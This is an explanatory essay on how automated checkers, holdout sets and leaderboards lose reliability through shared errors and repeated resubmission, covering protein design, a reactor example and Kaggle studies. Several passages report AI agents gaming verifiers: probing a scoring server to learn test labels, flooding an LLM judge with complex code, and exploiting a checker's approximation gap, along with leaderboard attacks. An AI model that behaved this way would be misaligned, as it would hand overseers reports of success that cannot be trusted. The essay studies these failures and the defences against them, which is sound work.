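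Researchers then began to check Rosetta's designs with AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* describes campaigns that used Rosetta to generate about 2 million designs per target. For each target, the researchers sent the laboratory about 15,000 designs chosen by physics-based filters and 5,000 chosen with AlphaFold2. Rosetta and AlphaFold2 work so differently that there was good reason to expect them to make different errors.

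AlphaFold2 worked well enough as a filter that another group asked why they should not design with it directly, as they recount in *Behind the Paper*. Their system, *BindCraft* (2024), starts from a random sequence and changes it step by step to raise the confidence of AlphaFold2 multimer, a version of the network trained on proteins bound to each other. A separate network then redesigns the parts of the binder that don't touch the target. The resulting designs go through a filter that includes AlphaFold2 monomer, which was never trained on bound proteins. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* calls this an "orthogonal check". Designs that pass go to the laboratory.

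The monomer network was not trained on bound proteins, so it can't have learned an error from them. But the two networks are versions of the same system, so they may well share other errors. In the first laboratory test, seven of nine designs bound to their target, PD-L1, a protein that helps control the immune system. Across all targets, *BindCraft* reports success rates from 10% to 100%. For the target with the lowest rate, about nine in ten of the tested designs did not bind, although they had passed the filter.

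That is not the filter's false-pass rate, which the researchers could calculate only by also testing designs that the filter rejected and counting how many of those don't bind.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic's AI models designed binders for 15 targets with little human input and ranked them mainly by the combined score of three structure-prediction networks. In the laboratory, 354 of 1,320 designs bound. The successes per target ranged from 72 of 90 for TREM2 to 0 of 90 for MBP. They were also high for VEGF-A (54 of 90) and IL-7Rα (49 of 90), and also low for BBF-14 (3 of 90) and 15-PGDH (1 of 30).

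The failures were hard to predict from the scores. The typical design for each of the three worst targets scored between 0.68 and 0.70, while the typical design for VEGF-A scored 0.72. All three networks assigned the MBP designs similar confidence to designs that worked against other targets, but none of the 90 MBP designs bound.

Shanehsazzadeh also scored the finished designs with seven other networks that were not used in the ranking score, which is close to a test of held-out checkers. The original three networks reached 0.52 and the seven new ones 0.57 on a measure of how well a score ranks binders above non-binders, where chance would give about 0.31. The new networks evidently improved the ranking a little, though part of the gain may come from averaging seven networks instead of three.

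### Measuring independence

Comparing the two models can't reveal errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this for judges. If a candidate's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error on it were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same, and so would every disagreement between judges. The scores are therefore compatible with many different amounts of shared error, and only outside evidence can be used to tell which amount is right. When two simulators disagree about a cooling plan, at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree, as happened in the 21 light trials.

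Engineers can directly measure how often the checker repeats the search model's mistakes by collecting plans that the search model passed but that other evidence shows are unsafe, then counting how many the checker passes. If it rejects 59 out of 59, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that its false-pass rate on such plans is below 5%, by the same calculation that gave 299 trials for a limit of 1%. The plans should come from the actual search, run with as many candidates as it will have in use, because the false-pass rate may rise with that number. If the engineers adjust the checker after seeing the results, they need new plans to measure it again.

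It would be hard to safely collect 59 reactor plans that pass the simulator but overheat. Very low rates are even harder to measure. Showing that two programs fail together on fewer than one input in a million would take about 3 million tests without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures for software that must almost never fail.

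Afrin and Shihab had a similar problem. They devised a way to calculate from real data a guaranteed limit on the overstatement, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

It takes less work to look for signs of dependence in advance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 language models the same open-ended questions and compressed each pair's answers together, as a file-compression program would. Texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than separately. Pairs of models whose answers had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared wrong answers fell from 0.167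 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different.

The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so engineers could use it to choose between possible checkers. But the relationship is weak (a rank correlation of about −0.2 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning), and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The method applies to language models, and nobody has shown that anything similar works for physical simulators.

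Listing two simulators' assumptions is probably a better way to start checking for shared mistakes than comparing how they are built. For example, a physics-based simulator might be written for a reactor with a clean cooling jacket. A neural network trained on plant records has the same assumption built in if all the records come from the weeks after a cleaning.

### Blind spots of real trials

A real trial contains no simulated physics that could be wrong, but it can still miss failures. In the real smart home, with real lights and commands, the 42 late lights were visible only for a fraction of a second. Anyone who looked after the lights had settled would have passed all 240 trials.

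The camera could also be wrong. Before each session, Zhan and colleagues tested whether it could tell if a light was on, and discarded sessions in which it could not. The problem was dusk in one early session and midday light in another.

When laboratories test proteins, a second laboratory can also fail in the same way as the first. Two laboratories independently measured 1,235 of Shanehsazzadeh's designs, and their results agreed on 89%. A sixteenth target, the mature form of the protein GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to the sensors in both laboratories. Neither could tell which of the 120 designs bound to it, though both could at least see that something had gone wrong.

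A real trial in the reactor could repeat the simulators' mistake without any such sign. If the engineers run the trial batches soon after cleaning the cooling jacket, its walls will have few deposits, which matches the simulators' assumption. Plan A would then look about as safe in the trial as it does in the simulators.

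## What the searcher learns from a rejection

When the checker rejects a plan, the searcher can revise it and submit again. The rejection depends on the checker's test conditions, so it can give the searcher information about them, which the searcher had none of when it chose the first plan. The more the searcher can learn from each answer, the more resubmitting weakens the check.

### The information in a verdict

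The less the searcher expected an answer, the more information it carries. An answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If a plan passes with probability p, the verdict therefore carries, on average,

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit on average, which happens when a pass and a failure are equally likely. If only 1% of submissions pass, the average is about 0.08 bits. The searcher then learns almost nothing from a failure (0.0145 bits), because they expect it, but learns 6.6 bits from a pass.

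*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how information from earlier answers can raise the risk of accepting an unsafe plan. Suppose any plan fixed in advance has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe and passing anyway. If k bits are enough to write down all the answers the searcher has seen, those answers can lead it to at most 2ᵏ different next plans, so the chance that the next plan is unsafe and passes is at most 2ᵏ × 5%. This limit is 80% after four bits and exceeds 100% after five, at which point it guarantees nothing. It describes the worst case, in which the searcher makes the best possible use of every bit.

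### What richer answers give away

The reactor checker could return much more than a verdict. The table shows the maximum information in each kind of answer, in bits, which is log₂ of the number of possible answers.

| Answer | Example | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail | 2 | 1 |
| Failed requirement | Peak temperature (one of seven requirements, or a pass) | 8 | 3 |
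| Score | 6 overheatings in 299 trials | 300 | 8.2 |
| Margin | 4.2 °C over the limit, to the nearest 0.1 °C in a range of 100 °C | 1,000 | 10 |
| Failing scenario | Feed temperature, feed purity and water temperature, each to one part in 1,000 | 1 billion | 30 |

Scores and verdicts typically carry less information than their maximum, but a score still carries far more than a verdict. Suppose a plan overheats in 2% of conditions and the searcher already knows this. The number of overheatings in 299 trials then carries about 3.3 bits, while the verdict carries 0.024 bits. All of this information is about how many of the conditions drawn for that test happened to cause overheating, so it helps the searcher only if the checker reuses the same conditions for the next submission.

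The number of bits in an answer does not measure how much it helps the searcher. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score. One task was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to a faster and more successful search than the natural alternative of counting the cylinders that touched. A count stays the same when two cylinders move closer without touching, so it cannot guide the search toward making them touch.

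### Adding up weak answers

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) gives an example in which a scientist gets a false success from noise. The scientist has n samples, each with d features and a target value y, and is looking for a weighted sum of the features that predicts y. All the numbers are independent random noise, so no such sum exists. To test a candidate, the holdout multiplies its prediction by y in each sample and averages the products. The candidate passes if this average is above 1, although the true average is 0.

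With 100 samples and 1,000 features, the steps are as follows.

1. The scientist tests each feature on its own. By chance, the average product is typically about 0.08 above or below zero, so all 1,000 candidates fail by a wide margin.
2. The scientist looks at the scores of these failures and notes which are positive and which are negative.
3. The scientist gives each feature a weight of +1/√1,000 if its score was positive and −1/√1,000 if it was negative.
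4. All 1,000 chance effects now push the same way. The combined score is about 1,000 × 0.08/√1,000 ≈ 2.5, and the candidate passes.

If the scientist had fixed all 1,001 candidates in advance, 100 samples would have been more than enough to reject them all. The trick depends on knowing the direction of each failure. Pass or fail verdicts alone would have shown only that 1,000 weak candidates had failed, as expected, so Nakkiran and Błasiok propose that a holdout should return only pass or fail. They say that the example could describe an "honest, yet not careful enough" scientist. Trying features one at a time and combining the promising ones is fairly natural.

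A reactor searcher might do the same by submitting 1,000 small changes to a failed plan, seeing the number of overheatings for each, and combining the changes that lowered it. Some of these changes would really help, but others would only happen to suit the 299 test conditions, and the combined plan would include both.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on machine-learning competitions. Participants guess the secret labels of a test set, and a public leaderboard shows the error of each submission. The experiment uses 12,000 labels, each 0 or 1, and the leaderboard scores 4,000 of them. The attacker does not know which 4,000 and never looks at the data. It submits many random lists of labels, discards every list with an error above 50%, and combines the rest by a majority vote on each label.

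A random list is right on half of the scored labels, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The lists that the attacker keeps beat 50% by about 0.6 points on average. Voting amplifies this advantage. If the attacker submits 1,000 lists and keeps about 500, the majority vote will be right on about 61% of the 4,000 scored labels but only half of the other 8,000. The false advantage is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of scored labels.

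Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works with scores accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 0.0158 here. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded its scores to 0.00001 at the time.

The attacker uses only whether each score is above or below 50%. A checker that reported only whether a list's error was at most 50% would be just as vulnerable, because with the bar at chance, each verdict reveals a full bit. Returning only a verdict therefore protects the checker only if weak submissions almost always fail, as in the example with 1,000 features, where the bar was ten standard deviations above chance.

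A very precise score allows a more direct attack. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents sent predictions to a server that held the true test labels and returned only a score. To find a label, an agent submitted each of the two possible predictions for that example, kept its other predictions the same, and saw which version scored higher. The agents used this method, which none of the researchers had predicted, on the five examples they were least sure about.

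### Why passes leak too

If passes are rare, a pass gives the searcher far more information than a failure does. This doesn't weaken the check if the searcher stops after a pass, but a searcher that builds its next submission on the accepted one is using information the checker revealed.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's defence against the boosting attack, shows a participant a new score only if the submission is significantly better than that participant's previous best. Otherwise it repeats the old score. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found a way around it for small samples. They simulated 120 samples with 1,000 features, shuffled the outcomes so that no feature could really predict them, and used about a third of the samples for the leaderboard.

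The attacker submits a model for each feature in turn and keeps the last feature that improved the displayed score. It then pairs that feature with each of the others, keeps the last one that improved the score, and continues adding features this way. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the leaderboard was about 0.4. Its expected error on the final scoring set was close to 1, no better than always predicting the average. The attack worked even though the Ladder showed scores only for the submissions that succeeded.

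### Handing back the failing case

Some methods give the searcher each failing case on purpose. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) provides a theory of one such method, counterexample-guided synthesis, which writes programs automatically. A learner proposes a program that fits every example it has seen. An oracle, typically a verification tool, checks the program against a formal specification. If the program is wrong, the oracle returns a counterexample, such as an input for which the program gives the wrong output. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and proposes another program, and this repeats until the oracle finds nothing wrong.

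Learning from counterexamples is much faster than learning from bare rejections, because a rejection rules out only one program, while a counterexample rules out every program that makes the same mistake. If the learner is choosing from a finite set of programs, the process must end, because each counterexample removes at least one of them. Jha and Seshia show that the learner needs at least as many counterexamples as the set's teaching dimension, the number of well-chosen examples a teacher would need to single out any program in the set.

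They also assume that the oracle answers every query correctly, so any program it accepts is correct, however much the learner has found out about the oracle. An exact checker has no errors for the searcher to learn, so it can safely explain every rejection.

The reactor checker is not exact. A plan that overheats in 2% of conditions will overheat in about six of the 299 test conditions, and has only a 0.2% chance of passing. Suppose the checker returns six failing conditions and the searcher adds a rule for each, which turns on extra coolant when the feed and the water match that condition exactly. The revised plan is certain to pass if the checker uses the same 299 conditions again, but it still overheats in almost 2% of new ones.

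More test conditions would make this kind of patching harder but would not help with systematic error. If the checker assumes a clean cooling jacket, it will never return a counterexample in which deposits cause the overheating. Counterexamples steer the search away from plans that the checker rejects, towards safe plans and unsafe plans that the checker wrongly accepts. In the earlier example with independent errors, the checker would wrongly accept 25 of the 500 unsafe plans that got through the search. With enough counterexamples, the searcher would stop submitting the other 475.

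Georgiev and colleagues met a version of this problem in some tasks where a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function always being positive, but the checker tested a discrete approximation of it. They report that the search sometimes exploited the gap between the condition and the approximation instead of finding a genuine solution.

A searcher can also learn the checker's errors from bare verdicts, if it receives enough verdicts. Developers often train language models by having an automatic verifier pass or fail each answer and making the answers that pass more likely. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents with a verifier that relies partly on a language model as a judge. An agent trained on the verifier's verdicts learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. An extra check on style stopped this.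 *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which models meet the verifier's criteria for a correct answer without doing the reasoning that the task was meant to require.

The verifier's own answers cannot reveal such errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that passes every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. They compare a world in which all the accepted answers are correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so no algorithm that reads only the training records can tell which world it is in, however many verdicts the records contain. Independent audits of some accepted answers do help. In an experiment with a language model, they reversed a trend in which the reward rose while correctness fell.

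Engineers can also use failing cases to repair the checker. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop in which a "hacker" looks for ways to pass without completing the task, and a "fixer" uses what the hacker finds to patch the verifier. An audit of five benchmarks found that many tasks had verifiers that could be exploited even without access to their source code. After the reactor engineers patch their checker, though, they should hide the repaired version from the searcher that helped find its faults.

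### What people pass on

A checker may return only "fail" to the search program but list every failing condition in its log. Suppose an engineer reads the log, notices that most cases of overheating occurred when the cooling water was warm, and redesigns the plan to start cooling earlier on warm days. The next plan then depends on the test data, even though the program received none of it.

Dwork and colleagues count human analysts' decisions among the ways people reuse a holdout set. Their bound applies to people as well as programs, because it depends only on how much information reaches the next choice. An engineer who tells a colleague that the plan "nearly passed" reveals a rough score as well as the verdict.

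A small hint can help a search a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that satisfy a condition about lines. In a grid of q² points, its sets left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without saying how. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually left out about that many points.

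Searchers can also share what they learn. Wen and colleagues ran agents that posted their findings to a common forum, where one agent's discovery could help all the others. If several design teams submit plans to the same checker and talk to each other, the engineers should treat them as one searcher.

### The cost of a bare "fail"

Rejecting a plan without giving details also hurts honest designers. Plan B is acceptable, but it would fail a check of 299 real trials 83% of the time. A plan that overheats in 2% of conditions would fail the same check 99.8% of the time. Suppose an engineer thinks a new plan is equally likely to be as good as plan B or as bad as the 2% plan. A rejection should raise the probability of the bad case only from 50% to 54%, which does little to help the engineer decide whether to redesign the plan or blame bad luck.

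Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested how much a better explanation of a failure helps language models in text-based computer games. They gave the models up to four calls per game and compared raw error messages with feedback that stated where the failure was, what value caused it, and which alternatives were allowed. Over 50 games, the fuller feedback raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for another. Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives, since models given only the location and the value did little better than with the raw messages.

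These were small models in simple games, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reactor design. But the engineers can provide some of the most useful information without the held-out test, by publishing the pump's flow limits and the full list of safety requirements before anyone submits a plan. This reveals nothing about the 299 test conditions.

Nakkiran and Błasiok argue that returning only a verdict has no drawback in their setting, where the aim is to prevent false discoveries. Competition organisers also want better models, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues object that limiting submissions and rounding scores makes it harder for participants to improve theirs. The reactor engineers likewise want to reject unsafe plans but also need a plan they can accept.

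Designers can repair their plans using full failure reports from a separate set of diagnostic conditions, or a separate simulator, and then submit them to the held-out checker, which returns only a pass or fail. They would probably overfit the diagnostic set after a while, but a plan that passed the diagnostics only through overfitting would still have to pass the held-out check, about which its designers had learned almost nothing.

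## How many resubmissions a check survives when its only errors are chance

A checker that returns only a pass or a fail can survive many resubmissions if its only errors come from sampling and the engineers retire it after the first pass. In the reactor example, a check that allows 100 submissions needs about two and a half times as many test conditions as a check that allows one, and a check that allows a million needs less than six times as many.

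If the checker's model of the reactor is right, an unsafe plan can pass only when the random test conditions happen to miss those in which the plan would make the reactor overheat.

### The Generic Holdout theorem

Nakkiran and Błasiok use the name Generic Holdout for a holdout set that answers only pass or fail. Let s be the submission budget, the largest number of plans the searcher may submit. Let k be the number of passes after which the searcher must stop. Let p be the highest probability with which an unsafe plan passes if someone chose it without learning anything about the test conditions. Their Theorem 1 is that

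Pr(the checker passes any unsafe plan) ≤ sᵏ p.

If the searcher stops at the first pass, k is 1 and the limit is s times p. A searcher that chose all s plans in advance would face the same limit, even though the searcher in the theorem chooses each plan after seeing the verdicts on all the earlier ones.

The proof for k = 1 is short.

1. Fix everything that influences the searcher apart from the verdicts: the search model, the diagnostic tests and any random numbers the search program uses. None of these depends on the checker's test conditions.
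2. This settles the first plan. If it passes, the process ends.
3. If the first plan fails, the searcher has learned one thing, that it failed. This settles the second plan. The third plan is whatever the searcher submits after two failures, and so on.
4. There is therefore a single list of s plans, settled before the first submission. The searcher works down the list until a plan passes.
5. Each unsafe plan on the list would pass with probability at most p. The probability that at least one of them would pass is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most s times p. (Statisticians call this step the union bound.)
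6. The limit holds whatever was fixed in step 1, so it also holds on average when the search is random.

The verdicts determine how far down the list the searcher gets, but they can't change what is on it. 100 verdicts could carry up to 100 bits of information, but a history that contains only failures can be recorded as the number of failures so far, which takes less than seven bits for a number up to 100.

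Nobody has to write the list out. Nakkiran and Błasiok imagine a scientist who pretends that each new hypothesis has failed, goes on to the next, and then tests them all at once. This would be just as sound statistically, but each hypothesis may take a lot of work, and the scientist wouldn't know how many to prepare. If each cooling plan takes a day of optimization, the reactor searcher would rather submit plans one at a time and stop when one passes.

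Suppose the engineers want two plans, one for summer and one for winter, and let the search continue after the first pass. The later plans can depend on which submission passed, so there is more than one possible list. With 100 submissions, the searcher could submit 100 different plans before any pass, one for each possible number of failures. After a pass, the next plan depends on when that pass came and how many failures have followed it, which adds 4,950 possible plans, for a total of 5,050.

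For any s and k, the number of plans that the searcher might ever submit is

C(s, 1) + C(s, 2) + … + C(s, k),

where C(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j submissions out of s. This is never more than sᵏ, and the union bound then gives the theorem. (The count printed in the original proof contains a misprint, but the limit is correct.) Each further pass multiplies the limit by up to s, so the method suits a searcher who needs only a few accepted plans.

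### The reactor check with a submission budget

An unsafe cooling plan overheats in at least 1% of conditions, so it survives n random conditions with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. If the engineers allow no overheating in the test and want a total risk of at most 5% over the whole budget, they need

s × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(s / 0.05) / −ln 0.99.

The last two columns of the table give the probability of passing for two safe plans, one that truly overheats in 0.1% of conditions and one that overheats in 0.02%.

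| Submissions allowed | Test conditions | 0.1% plan passes | 0.02% plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 528 | 59% | 90% |
| 100 | 757 | 47% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 1,215 | 30% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 | 19% | 72% |

Multiplying the budget by ten adds about 229 conditions, however large the budget already is. For two accepted plans out of 100 submissions, the engineers would need 1,147 conditions.

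They have to decide how many submissions to allow first, because the number of conditions depends on it. Suppose they draw 299 conditions for a single submission and then allow 100 submissions. The theorem's limit on the risk of accepting an unsafe plan is now 495%, which guarantees nothing. The true risk depends on how much the plans' failures overlap. If each of 100 unsafe plans overheats in a different 1% of conditions, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one passes all 299 random conditions. If all 100 plans overheat in the same 1%, they pass or fail together, and the risk stays at 5%. The theorem has to cover the first case, although plans from one search will often be closer to the second.

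Reusing the conditions saves data but not running time, since every submitted plan has to be tested on all 757. This matters if the conditions are records of real feed and weather, because the plant has a limited number of them. If a simulator can freely generate new conditions, the engineers might as well draw new ones for every submission. Each test would still need 754 conditions. Fresh draws stop the searcher from learning about the next test, but each of 100 unsafe plans could still pass by chance.

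A larger budget also makes good plans more likely to fail the test. A plan that overheats in 0.1% of conditions, a tenth of the limit, passes the 757-condition test only 47% of the time. Plan B, at 0.6%, passes about 1% of the time. Resubmitting the same plan doesn't help, because the same conditions would produce the same verdict.

Submitting other safe plans can help. Nakkiran and Błasiok show that the chance of at least one pass is no lower than the best plan on the list would have on its own. The engineers can also change the pass rule, since the theorem applies to any test with a known p. With 996 conditions and one overheating allowed, the risk over 100 submissions is still below 5%, and the 0.1% plan passes 74% of the time, the same as with a single submission and 299 conditions.

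### Retiring the checker after a rejection

The argument also works with passes and rejections swapped. Suppose the plant makes a different product every week, each product needs its own cooling plan, and nearly all the plans are good. The engineers keep using the checker while plans pass and retire it after the first rejection. Until then the searcher has seen only passes, so there is again a single list of plans, and the risk of accepting an unsafe one is at most s times p. If the engineers retire the checker after k rejections, the limit is again sᵏ p.

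Dwork and colleagues had already published a method of this kind, called SparseValidate, with one budget for all queries and another for queries that fail validation. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could use it for large public data sets, such as genetic data that many research groups analyse. The journal would withhold part of the data, review each paper as usual, and test the findings on the withheld data just before publication. The withheld data would stop being reliable for testing only after catching several false findings.

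This needs a test that good plans rarely fail. The strict reactor test, with 757 conditions and no overheating allowed, rejects a plan that overheats in only 0.1% of conditions more than half the time, so the engineers would probably have to retire the checker within the first few weeks. They would need more conditions and a pass rule that tolerates some overheating.

### Checkers that return scores

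A checker that reports a score for every submission wears out much faster. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, set out how much test data a developer needs to measure a model's error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong. For one model, the test set needs

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

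examples. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 738. For T models chosen in advance, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 2T, and 100 models need only 1,659 examples. But if the developer sees each score before building the next model, this formula no longer guarantees anything. The simple remedy is a new test set for every model, which for 100 models means 165,900 examples in all.

The number of test examples needed now grows roughly in proportion to the number of submissions. Reusing one test set and reporting every score does no better in the worst case. Under the boosting attack, the false advantage grows as √(k/n), where k is now the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so n must grow in proportion to k to keep the false advantage constant.

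Hubis and colleagues' system reports one of five signals instead of an exact score, and they say it can need about a tenth as many examples as using a new test set each time. Two other methods from 2015 also limit what the searcher sees or make it less exact.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, gives the analyst full access to a training set, but only the algorithm can access the holdout set. The analyst submits a quantity to estimate, such as a model's accuracy, and Thresholdout calculates its average on both sets. It then compares the two averages, adding some random noise to the comparison. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. If they differ by more, the analyst has overfitted the training set, and Thresholdout returns the holdout average with noise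 added. Each time this happens, it deducts one from a budget, B, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

Dwork and colleagues gave an analyst 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no model could be right more than half the time. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a model. Its measured accuracy was over 63% with an ordinary holdout, but within four percentage points of the true 50% with Thresholdout. When 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

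The required holdout size depends on the total number of queries only through logarithms, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. The number of overfitted queries matters much more. When the budget B of overfitted queries is large, the holdout has to grow roughly as √B, so allowing four times as many requires about twice as much data. An aggressive optimizer may overfit with most of its submissions, which would use up the budget quickly.

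The guarantee also requires a large holdout set. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 0.05, a 5% risk and the smallest possible budget, the theorem requires about 5.5 million examples. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings in their experiment than the proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

All accounts that query the holdout set have to share one budget. If each account had its own budget, someone with ten accounts could submit ten times as many overfitted queries.

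#### The Ladder

In the basic version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the leaderboard shows an improvement only if it exceeds a fixed margin η, and rounds the new score to a multiple of η. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a team can see at most about 1/η improvements. Even after thousands of submissions, a short record of when the improvements came and how large they were therefore contains everything the team has learned from the leaderboard. The proof applies the union bound over all possible records, much as in the Generic Holdout.

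With the best choice of η, the error of the displayed best score is at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error of ordinary score reporting can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), which leaves some room for a better method.

They tested a version that sets its own margin under the boosting attack. It gained only a small bias, because each success makes the next one harder. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, and the few changes in the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. So the defence costs honest participants little, at least when the test set is large. (Chaibub Neto and colleagues'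 attack on the Ladder used about 40 leaderboard samples.)

If the leaderboard runs a separate Ladder for each team, the guarantee holds only if nobody uses several accounts. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, calculated that for M accounts and a precision of ε, the test set has to grow as M/ε³, ignoring logarithms. One account requires on the order of 1,000 examples for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01, and ten accounts require ten times as many. A participant who opens a new account for each submission sees every score, so the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

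Showing exact ranks without scores is no safer. In Zheng's attack, the attacker submits a random guess from one account, then changes a single label and submits the result from a second account. Whichever account ranks higher has that label right. The attacker then changes another label in the better guess and submits the result from the lower-ranked account. If that account overtakes the other, the new label is right. If it doesn't move, the old label was right. By repeating this step, the attacker eventually gets every label right. Blum and Hardt suggest a safer design that runs one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, so it doesn't matter who sent a submission.

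The reactor engineers have the same problem if they give each design team its own budget of submissions. A check with 757 conditions limits the total risk to 5% for 100 submissions, but if ten teams make 100 submissions each, that limit rises to about 50%. Keeping it at 5% with a shared budget of 1,000 submissions takes 986 conditions, with the checker retired for everybody after the first design passes.

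### What happens to test sets in practice

Most reused test sets that researchers have examined showed much less overfitting than the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but Kaggle hides the private scores until the end and uses them to choose the winner. If participants overfit the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

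Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. In a competition on predicting voting outcomes, participants made 35,247 submissions, and the submissions' scores on the two parts were almost identical. With that many submissions, the boosting attack would have gained about eight percentage points on a two-label test set of that size. Some competitions showed a gap among the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public part, but it was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

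The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or uneven splits. One public test set contained only 90 examples. Another competition had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, but say a reliable recommendation would need a broader investigation.

Individual participants can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Higgs boson competition that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports a much larger gap in a brain tumour competition, where public and private scores were on entirely different scales. A gap that large could also come from the data split, as in the worst case Roelofs and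 colleagues found.

#### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Also in 2019, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar published new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They followed the original collection methods as closely as they could. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 11–14% on the new ImageNet set and by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set. But the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on the new images as on the old ones.

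If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost their lead, since their designers had adapted most to the old images. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. Roelofs and colleagues are more cautious, because a newly built test set makes it hard to separate the effect of those differences from the effect of reuse. The Kaggle data don't have this problem, since the public and private parts usually come from a single random split. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were "deeply surprised" that such widespread reuse had caused so little overfitting.

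#### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two of images or signals and three of text. In each run, they trained one model design with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They picked the best combination twice, once by validation score and once by test score, and compared the test accuracy of the two choices.

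Fregonara and colleagues found that choosing settings on the test set raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the design. On the smaller benchmarks in their main results, the gains reached about 1.6 points. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. Choosing with and without the test set led to the same settings in almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs. When they tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 other images, the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise.

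Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is often fairly harmless and that researchers should report it openly. The evidence is good for what it covers, but random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, and each result comes from a single search with only 30 trials. They say the effect could be larger with a method that uses earlier scores, or after years of reuse by many groups.

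Stable rankings offer little reassurance about the reactor check. Its pass mark is fixed, so a rise in scores can let an unsafe plan pass even if every plan gains equally.

#### Why the damage is usually small

One explanation is that different models make similar predictions. If 1,000 submissions mostly get the same examples wrong, they have far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to get lucky. The same is true when 100 unsafe cooling plans all overheat in the same 1% of conditions.

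Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, which is that many people look at the test score only to see whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best. They are in effect applying the Ladder's rule, even if the leaderboard shows them more than that.

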